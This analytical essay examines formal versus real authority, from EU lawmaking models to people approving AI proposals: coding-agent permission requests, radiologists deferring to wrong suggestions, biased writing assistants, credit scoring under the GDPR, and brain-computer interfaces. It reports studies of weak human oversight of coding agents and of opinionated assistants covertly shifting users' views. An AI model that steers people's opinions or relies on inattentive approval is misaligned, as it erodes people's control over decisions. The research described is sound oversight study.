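The model places the three institutions on a line from −1, for the least European integration, to 1, for the most. The default differs between policy areas, and Görlach and Motz assume the defaults are spread evenly along the line. The Commission first decides whether a draft is worth the effort. The Parliament and the Council can then accept, reject or amend it, or open informal three-way talks to find a text that everyone prefers to the default. Görlach and Motz looked for the ideals, degrees of patience and other values that best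 reproduced how often each institution had agreed at each stage. They estimated the Council's ideal at −0.24, the Commission's at −0.20 and the Parliament's at 0.93.

With these values, the Parliament scores 0.36, the Council 0.06 and the Commission 0.04. The Parliament's apparent dominance depends on changing only one institution's wishes at a time. Slightly more than half of the defaults lie between the Parliament's ideal and those of the other two. In those areas the Parliament wants more integration, the others want less, and nothing passes. Policy would move if the Parliament came to share the Council's view, because all three would then agree. If the Council instead came to share the Parliament's view, the Commission could still block the change by not drafting a law. The Council's and the Commission's vetoes make each other redundant, just as the chair's veto is redundant once the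 secretary has one.

When Görlach and Motz treat the Commission and the Council as a single party, it scores 0.63. They attribute this to the default, which averages 0, about 0.2 from the ideals of the Commission and the Council and more than 0.9 from the Parliament's. Deadlock therefore leaves policy close to what the Commission and the Council want, and their vetoes prevent a large move that they would dislike. The Parliament can also block any change, but doing so mostly protects policies it wants to change. Its veto is valuable only where integration has already gone far. When the default is near 0.9, the Parliament can hold its position against both of the others and is close to being a dictator.

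Several simulations support the conclusion that vetoes matter most. If the Council and the Parliament swap ideal positions, their scores swap too. Abolishing the rule that sometimes requires unanimity in the Council has almost no effect, since every institution keeps its veto. Under the older consultation procedure, which covered about half of new proposals before the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, the Council could ignore the Parliament's opinion. When this procedure is simulated, the Parliament scores about zero and the Council scores 0.93.

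In another simulation, the Commission must draft a law in every policy area and cannot withdraw any. The Council's score rises from 0.06 to 0.58, because the Commission can no longer block laws on the Council's behalf, while the Commission's score barely changes. On these figures, the Commission's exclusive right to propose laws matters mainly because the Commission can decline to propose them.

This result partly reflects how the model treats the informal talks. In the model, the talks always produce a weighted average of what the three institutions like best among the policies they all prefer to the default, whatever the Commission wrote in its draft, so a skillful first draft has little chance to affect the outcome. The explanation based on the default also assumes that defaults are spread evenly, which the data do not establish. The model predicts that the Commission will almost always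 accept the Parliament's first amendments, but it accepted them all only about three quarters of the time in the first half of the period. The 2024 version of the paper leaves out the European estimate.

Görlach and Motz also calculated the scores with random ideals for the three institutions and a random default. The scores were nearly equal, at 0.23 for the Parliament, 0.23 for the Council and 0.21 for the Commission. Napel and Widgrén (2006), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, also gave members of the Parliament and the Council similar preferences, but found the Council about ten times as influential as the Parliament in the final stage of codecision.

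The likely reason is that Görlach and Motz model the Council as one person whose ideal policy can be anywhere, while Napel and Widgrén model its qualified majority rule. When a law needs a large majority of governments, the deciding vote belongs to a government relatively satisfied with the default. This makes the Council harder to please than a parliament that decides by simple majority, so agreements stay close to the default. On this account, the Council's advantage comes from its voting rule, even if its members want the same things as members of the Parliament.

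## People approving what an AI system proposes

Many people who approve the work of AI systems can't tell whether they prefer a proposal to the default, as the chair of the tennis club can in most of the models so far. A programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, may have to decide whether to let it run a command he doesn't understand. A doctor may see a suggested diagnosis that would take an hour to check. Both can refuse, but the value of that right depends on how often they know enough to use it well.

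### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled this problem for a boss and a subordinate. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In companies, people often have one without the other. Top executives, for example, have the right to reject a division's projects but often rubber-stamp them.

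In the model, several possible projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for the boss. She learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. Her subordinate learns the same with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite, and she accepts because she would do worse by guessing. If neither is informed, they do no project. She therefore adopts his recommendation with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

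Suppose the boss is so busy that *E* is 0.05, while the subordinate knows the work well and *e* is 0.9. The subordinate's choice then prevails in 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, of cases, although the boss could overrule it every time.

The model also gives the value of her formal authority. Let *B* be the value to her of her favorite project, and *α* the fraction of *B* she can expect from his favorite. Leaving aside the effort of studying the projects, she expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. If she gave him the right to decide, he would follow her advice only when he knew nothing himself, and she would expect *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. The difference is *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, so her right to decide matters only when both are informed. The table uses *e* = 0.9, *α* = 0.6 and *B* = 100.

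| Chance that the boss is informed | Her choice prevails | His choice prevails | Nothing happens | What her right to decide adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 18 |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 32.4 |

This boss has more than a veto, because she can replace the subordinate's project with her own. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that his favorite project is at least as good for her as no project. Under that assumption, a veto alone would be useless to her, however much she knew. A veto helps against proposals that would do harm, and they describe one such case in a footnote. If one project would lose money and the subordinate can prove what each project is worth, even an uninformed boss can demand proof that he isn't proposing the bad one.

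His real authority also depends on her trust. If she expected his favorite to do her more harm than good, she would refuse everything she hadn't studied. As her trust grows, she has less reason to study, since the gain from a small increase in *E* is proportional to 1 − *αe*. Raising *α* from 0.6 to 0.95 when *e* is 0.9 cuts that gain by more than two thirds. She also learns less when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

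A programmer can have good reason to approve an AI's commands without reading them. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy 1,000 minutes of work. Checking a command then saves six seconds on average, so a programmer who takes longer than that to check one saves time by approving them all. This reasoning fails if dangerous commands are more common than the programmer thinks, and someone who never checks is unlikely to find out.

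Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in a boss who rarely intervenes, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects to get his way. That advantage is hard to extend to an AI system, whose effort doesn't obviously depend on how often its user overrules it.

### Why firms separate proposing from ratifying

Companies require approval even if busy superiors mostly approve what they receive. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) explains this practice by dividing a decision into four steps. *Initiation* produces the proposals, *ratification* selects which ones to carry out, *implementation* carries them out, and *monitoring* measures and rewards the performance of the people responsible. In large companies, the same managers usually initiate and implement a decision, while others ratify and monitor it.

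The managers know details that would be hard to pass up the hierarchy, so it makes sense for them to write the proposals. But they are mostly spending other people's money and may favor projects that benefit themselves, which is harder to do when someone else must ratify the proposals. Harrington gave much the same reason for letting a wise senate propose laws but not enact them. Fama and Jensen think one person can efficiently both propose and ratify in a small firm whose owner knows the business and bears the losses.

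In Fama and Jensen's account, a board of directors can ratify managers' proposals and also hire, fire and set the pay of top managers. It learns about each manager's proposals from the other managers and from people lower down, and its outside members have reputations to protect. Someone who approves an AI system's request often has only the request and the system's own explanation of it. As evidence, Fama and Jensen point out that successful organizations of many kinds, from corporations to charities, separate proposing decisions from ratifying them. This suggests that ratification is worthwhile when it comes with these other powers, though it doesn't show how often a board catches a bad proposal.

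### Permission requests

Coding agents give unusually good data on approval because their software can record every approval and refusal. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

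Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to run commands but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably safe, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They may reject plans more often because a plan is easier to judge than a command and more depends on it.

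To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, the same as the busy boss's chance of being informed in the example above.

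An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so the human veto was almost entirely redundant.

Anthropic published these results to explain why, starting in August 2026, it was making this classifier the default reviewer in place of the user. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own files. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because they were low throughout. The experiment is good evidence that repeated requests make people less attentive, but weaker evidence of how many dangerous commands people approve on their own projects.

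Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

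Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate starts without permission and the boss can stop him later. Stopping a project that has begun is costly, so the boss does it only when she expects a large loss from letting it continue. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is closer to amending a proposal than vetoing it.

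These figures don't show whether users stepped in soon enough to prevent mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have found the agent reliable, so the change may partly reflect who kept using it. A turn with no permission requests may also include more work, and so more occasions to interrupt.

The agent also affects which decisions reach the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped on its own, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches. A user who has turned off permission requests and isn't watching closely depends on the agent to raise the right questions, which gives the agent a kind of gatekeeping power.

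### Good and bad advice

Approval is useful if people accept good proposals and refuse bad ones. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on a standard scale and saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

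| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. Experience helped more when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the cases wrong. A test using only good suggestions would therefore have missed most of the benefit of experience. The researchers simulated the AI product, and after a run of correct suggestions they made it wrong unusually often. The results show how readily experts defer to advice they trust, but they don't measure how many errors occur in hospitals.

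Approval worked much better in part of a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. The tenfold figure may refer to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10 percent or less. The review also finds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The system's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

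People with the final say can also miss much of the benefit of good advice. In a 2024 randomized trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access could consult the model as they liked, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a veto.

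*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people kept their own views more often. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had biased, and could change their own. Participants switched 32.7 percent of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed.

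Giving an answer first may have made participants more willing to stand by it, although judging faces also takes less expertise than reading mammograms. The design also records what each person would have decided alone, which an approval rate can't show, just as the club's minutes can't show what budget the chair would have written. But participants' judgments became more biased as they worked with the system, so the first answers they gave later on were not fully independent of it.

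AI suggestions can increase or reduce bias in people's choices. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports an experiment in which about 190 people chose character traits for men and women after reading descriptions by a language model. Descriptions that fit gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that went against them had the opposite effect. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. An organization whose staff accept suggestions that reduce bias should therefore expect them to accept suggestions that increase it too.

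### Drafts that change the writer's mind

A draft can also change the opinions a person uses to judge it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as evaluated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterward.

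Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested biased completions. Their attitudes in a later survey moved toward the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The second experiment covered four topics with 1,097 participants. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's views before and after.

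Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift in opinion of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The right to refuse a suggestion therefore gave them little protection, because they had to read it before refusing. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warnings about possible bias, given before or after the task, didn't reduce the effect. A fixed list of the same arguments changed people's views less, so receiving the arguments while writing seems to matter.

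Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the scale's length. Suppose the chair's ideal budget moved by the same fraction of the club's line, from 50 to 62.5. With a default of 30, she would now sign anything up to 95 instead of 70, so the treasurer would get the 80 he wants. A budget of 80 is 17.5 points from her new ideal, while 70 was 20 points from her old one. But 80 is 10 points farther than 70 from what she originally wanted. Lukes described a similar power over people's wishes, but here an experiment can measure the change.

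For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues analyzed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, using a replay of each person's session to help them remember it. The assistant offered text whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds, so suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they thought. Many then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of continuing to look for their own ideas.

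Seeing a suggestion about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished text, even after controlling for text that writers had accepted directly. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. They had complete formal authority, since they could accept, refuse or amend any suggestion or write something else entirely, but the suggestions had still influenced which ideas they considered.

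The assistant adapted its suggestions to what people had already written, so they may have been about to raise some of these topics anyway. The researchers also made the assistant one-sided so that its influence would be easier to see, and an ordinary assistant may have smaller effects. The randomized experiments provide stronger evidence that opinions change than the interviews do, but the interviews help explain why writers don't notice.

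### When a credit score is a decision

European law has had to settle how involved a person must be for a decision to count as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

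*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

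The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The decision also had to affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, the bank refuses "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and Article 22 applied because the lender drew strongly on it.

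The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the information about its logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't have that information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judgment places legal duties on the party with real authority, even though another party has formal authority.

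Such a score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring met these requirements, and the Court left that question for it to decide.

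Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks where people take part in the decision but nearly always follow the score. On that reading, a high rate of agreement would be evidence of automation. As with permission requests, it is weak evidence on its own, because a careful loan officer might refuse the same people. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. The Court didn't examine individual loan files or say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. A better test would compare similar applicants with different scores to see whether the score changes the bank's decision.

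The EU data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be "meaningful" rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's result, with no actual influence on it, doesn't count. Authority alone doesn't meet this standard. Competence and data make the reviewer more likely to be informed, but she may still not check the result. Anthropic's testers were professionals who could refuse any command, and most of them still approved a dangerous one. A bank could test its reviewers in a similar way by occasionally giving them a score it knows to be wrong.

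The Court returned to automated credit assessments in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling helps the customer contest a refusal, but it doesn't ensure that an employee who approves the refusal understands the assessment.

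## AI suggestions in present brain-computer interfaces

A bank employee signs a refusal with her own hand, but software in a brain-computer interface has to infer from brain activity whether the user meant to sign, and other software may have written the text. Today's devices divide this work between person and machine in very different ways.

### Choosing among Grok's replies

Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can't speak and can move little besides his eyes and the corners of his mouth. He was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Its 1,024 electrodes record from his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and a program on his laptop turns the signals into cursor movements. According to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient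 to communicate using AI*, signals related to his tongue worked best for moving the cursor, and clenching his jaw worked best for clicking. Smith stresses that the implant "just reads how I wanna move" and does not pick up the words he thinks about.

Smith writes by steering the cursor around an on-screen keyboard, and he says the hardest thing about ALS is thinking faster than he can type. FOX 13 News' *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS* describes a chat application that he and Neuralink's team built. The application listens to the conversation and offers him replies written by Grok 3, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies. Smith picks one, and the computer plays it in a clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose a reply suggesting a bouquet of carrots. He called the idea creative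 and funny, and said the application is "not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation".

Grok proposes here and Smith decides. He is better placed than the chair of the tennis club, because he has several options to choose from and can always type his own reply. But suppose a 20-word reply takes him two minutes to type and ten seconds to choose. He will choose an option he likes less than his own words, unless the difference justifies making everyone wait nearly two minutes longer. If he refuses all the options, he replies late or not at all. Like the closed schools in Oregon, that default makes the offers easier to accept, although nobody designed it to pressure him.

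Smith also used Grok to answer questions on Musk's social network X, where he had announced that he was typing with his brain. One of his replies contained several em-dashes, which chatbots often use. Smith then told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that he had given Grok some text and asked it to turn that into full answers (Tangermann, *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*). "I am responsible ..." he said.

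An executive who signs a report written by her staff could say the same. Smith's statement makes clear who is responsible for the words, but readers still can't tell how different the replies would have been if he had written them himself. The carrots are an exception, because he credited the application with that idea.

The neurologist Eran Klein told the magazine that there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tangermann worries instead that Musk, who controls the implant, the chatbot and the network where the replies appear, might influence what Smith says. He gives no evidence that this has happened. The list of options would be the easiest place to exert such influence. In the example above, a thought missing from Grok's list takes Smith two minutes to express, while one on the list takes ten seconds.

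Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, places its electrodes inside a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. The signals are coarser, and users mostly get the equivalent of a click. In 2024 the company added a feature based on OpenAI's language models that suggests replies to a message for the user to choose from. The roles are the same as in Smith's application, but someone who can only click has to make many selections to spell out a single sentence. Rejecting the model's suggestions therefore takes a Synchron user more effort than it takes Smith, which makes the user's formal right to write something else less useful.

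### Composing a sentence for software to decode

Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, has an implant that works the other way round. In July 2023, surgeons in the BrainGate2 clinical trial placed four small electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man with ALS*, he has to try to form the words, not just think about what he wants to say, because the attempted movement produces the signals.

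Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these signals into probabilities for the basic sounds of English. A language model then assembles the sounds into likely sequences of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a larger language model compares the best candidates. About a year after the surgery, the larger model also began to take Harrell's recent sentences into account. Once Harrell has decided what to say, the software selects the words he most probably tried to say.

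The speech implants of 2023 got about one word in four wrong. Harrell's first results, published in 2024, had an error rate below 3 percent. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly two years of use. Harrell used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

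To measure accuracy, the researchers periodically asked Harrell to repeat sentences from a screen. Unlike the club's minutes, this test provides a record of what the person meant to say before the machine produced its version. When Harrell voiced the words as well as he could, the software got over 99 percent of them right at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed them, which tires him less, it got 96.5 percent right at about 50 words a minute. A decoder introduced later reached 99.2 percent accuracy.

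The software was less accurate in everyday conversation. Harrell rated each sentence himself, and was supposed to mark it correct only if it exactly matched what he had tried to say, including plurals. By his ratings, 53.3 percent of sentences were right immediately, he corrected another 12.9 percent, 26.1 percent were mostly right, and 7.7 percent were wrong. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If the software got 96.5 percent of words right and its errors were independent, about two thirds of such sentences would have no errors. The lower figure of 53.3 percent suggests that his own sentences are harder to decode than the ones in the test, although it also includes months with older versions of the software.

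NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* notes that other systems did not let users rate and correct statements in this way. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. When Harrell finishes a sentence, he rates it "Correct", "One word wrong", "Mostly correct" or "Incorrect", usually by resting his gaze on a button. He can also open a correction screen, which shows other sentences he may have meant. If none is right, he can select a word to see alternatives from another language model, add or delete words, or type with his eyes.

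With the first version of the device, he had to say the whole sentence again if a word was wrong, so his only power was to reject the sentence. He found this impractical, and the researchers gave him what amounts to a right to amend sentences. The table shows how he used it for the sentences he managed to make fully correct. The third column gives the time he would need to say a sentence of that length at his average speed.

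| Method | Average length | Time to say it | Time to correct it | Share of successful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another whole sentence | 9 words | 10 seconds | 18 seconds | 8.8% |
| Changing individual words | 18 words | 19 seconds | 46 seconds | 91.2% |

Correcting a sentence takes at least about twice as long as saying it, and often fails. With the latest version of the screen, Harrell spent an average of 62 seconds on each attempt and got a fully correct sentence 59 percent of the time. Earlier versions took 19 and 34 seconds, but attempts succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. Harrell evidently thought the extra accuracy was worth the wait. He changed about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected, so he was mostly repairing his own sentences instead of adopting the machine's.

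He explains his choices in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control*. He calls a sentence mostly correct if at least two thirds of it is right. He normally tries to fix a sentence with a single mistake, and he marks hopeless sentences as incorrect without opening the correction screen. Three or four times a week he turns the ratings off because he has moved out of range of the eye tracker or needs to speak quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1 percent of his sentences.

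Harrell's ratings are much more informative than an approval rate usually is, because "mostly correct" records that he settled for a sentence that was not fully right. Other people could not have known this from the text. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct, but the sentence is grammatical and a listener would have no reason to doubt that he had said it.

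The language model still affects what Harrell can say easily, because it favors word sequences that are common or fit the context. He reports that sentences of three words or fewer come out worse, since they give the decoder little context. He also suspects that most of his completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". A person who uses common phrasing needs fewer corrections than one who looks for an unusual word. This influence is much weaker than Grok's on Smith, because the model has to fit its words to the sounds Harrell tried to make, but it always favors more predictable wording.

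Harrell can stop the computer from reading a sentence aloud or typing it into an email, because it does so only after the sentence is complete. But the words appear on his screen while he is still speaking, and anyone in the room can read them. For those people, "Incorrect" retracts words they have already seen.

In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell lists a real-time voice, without the intermediate text, among the three improvements he most wants. He would be unable to check a sentence before others heard it, but so are people who speak with their mouths, and he badly wants to keep up with a noisy seven-year-old. A review step protects a person from the machine's mistakes but slows the conversation, and it becomes less valuable as the machine makes fewer mistakes.

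### Speech implants in 2026

Neuralink is now testing its own speech implant in a trial called VOICE. Quintet's September 2026 article *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* covers a company video of the third participant, a man with ALS named Terry. In October the company announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8 percent of words wrong. That is faster than Harrell's average, but at that error rate about half of all 11-word sentences would contain a mistake, so the user would still need a way to correct them.

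The trial is meant to include about six people, mainly to count complications in the year after surgery. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), points out that Neuralink did not say what kind of task produced these figures. The kind of task matters a good deal because it affects who proposes the words. If the participant was repeating sentences from a screen, the researchers chose the words, and the result shows how well the software decodes speech but not how well someone can use it to say what they want.

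Paradromics (2026), a Texas company with a fully implanted device called Connexus, drew this distinction when it announced its first participant's results in September. The participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, went beyond sentences selected by researchers by choosing her own words, answering open-ended questions and talking with her grandchildren on the phone. The announcement is good evidence that the device lets her compose, but answers to open questions are harder to score because only the speaker knows what she intended.

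### Sharing control of a cursor

Software can also help with the movement itself. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Three participants without paralysis and one with paralysis wore caps of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (EEG). A decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second program, the copilot, inferred what the person was trying to reach and helped move the cursor or arm to it.

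In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of several targets and stay on it briefly. With the copilot, the paralyzed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the earlier rate. In the other task, participants used the arm to move blocks to assigned places. The copilot located the blocks with a camera and helped pick them up and put them down. The paralyzed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not do the task without it.

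Here the user's brain signals push the cursor in one direction, the AI copilot adds its own push, and the cursor follows the combination. Neither proposes a move for the other to accept or refuse. A user who disagrees with the copilot has to steer against it, using the same weak signals it was added to help.

Even so, the copilot probably increased the participants' influence as well as their success. Researchers changed the target from trial to trial, and the copilot had to infer it from the person's signals, so a higher hit rate means that the outcome followed the person's aim more closely. Luck like that of the leader's little brother would not have produced that result.

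This holds for goals that the copilot can recognize. If all the targets lie in a ring, a copilot trained on them may pull the cursor toward the ring when the person wants to rest it in the middle. The experiment could not measure this effect, because the researchers assigned every goal and the copilot was designed for those goals. At home, a person may have goals that the designers did not anticipate.

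### Treating a brain response as a refusal

Smith rejects a reply by choosing another or typing his own, and Harrell rejects a sentence by looking at a button. Some researchers have tried instead to read disapproval directly from the brain. When people notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, EEG shows a characteristic change in voltage called an *error-related potential* within about half a second, mainly over the front and middle of the head. It occurs without any effort, so it could in principle work as a very quick veto.

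Ricardo Chavarriaga and José del R. Millán tested the idea in *Learning from EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2010). Participants watched a cursor move by itself, sometimes toward a target and sometimes away from it. After each move, a program checked for an error-related potential and, if it found one, made that move less likely in future. It recognized 75.8 percent of the wrong moves and 63.2 percent of the right ones.

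The second figure means 36.8 percent of the right moves also registered as mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 moves.

| Wrong moves | Wrong moves detected | Right moves mistaken for wrong ones | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 18 | 67% |
| 20 | 15 | 29 | 34% |
| 5 | 4 | 35 | 10% |

When half the moves are wrong, two alarms in three are genuine, but when only 5 percent are wrong, just one in ten is. A machine that treated every alarm as a veto would then stop mostly when the person had no objection. Better detectors would raise the share of genuine alarms, but that share would still fall as the machine made fewer mistakes. A program like Chavarriaga and Millán's avoids part of this problem by adding up evidence over many moves, which isn't possible with a veto over a single irreversible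 action.

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Andres Salazar-Gomez, Joseph DelPreto and colleagues let untrained volunteers correct a robot. The robot began to reach for one of two objects and switched to the other if the program detected an error-related potential. Sometimes the program missed the signal and the robot continued its mistake, which often produced a second error response in the participant. The researchers found that using both responses could greatly improve detection.

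With only two objects, refusing one is the same as choosing the other. In a 2018 experiment, DelPreto and other members of the group used three targets, so a refusal no longer identified the right one. The robot stopped when the program detected an error-related potential, and the person then directed it to the right target with arm gestures, detected by electrodes on the forearm. The robot chose correctly about 70 percent of the time on its own and more than 97 percent of the time with supervision. Much of that gain must have come from the gestures, which let the person amend the robot's choice. Someone who is completely paralyzed could not make these gestures.

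A user can notice an error without refusing it, so even a perfect detector would not show which errors he wants to refuse. Harrell notices mistakes in sentences that he rates mostly correct, and lets them through because the listener will understand. Error-related potentials can also reflect surprise, so a device that discarded every reply that startled Smith might have discarded the one he liked best, a suggestion to buy a horse lover a bouquet of carrots.

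### Cancelling a movement at the last moment

A device that acts on brain signals could also act too early. EEG usually shows a slow build-up, called the *readiness potential*, in the last second before a person makes a spontaneous movement. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues set up a contest between people and a BCI to test whether people can still cancel a movement once this build-up has started.

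Participants earned points by pressing a button whenever they chose, as long as no stop signal had appeared. The BCI had been trained to recognize each person's readiness potential, and it gave a stop signal as soon as it detected one. Participants could often still hold back, so the readiness potential had not committed them to moving. They could cancel the movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin, but after that they could not avoid starting to move.

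A readiness potential is therefore weak evidence of consent. A device that clicked as soon as it detected one would take away up to 800 milliseconds in which the person could still have changed their mind. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued in 2012 that the early part of the build-up may largely reflect random fluctuations in brain activity, which would make the readiness potential even weaker evidence.

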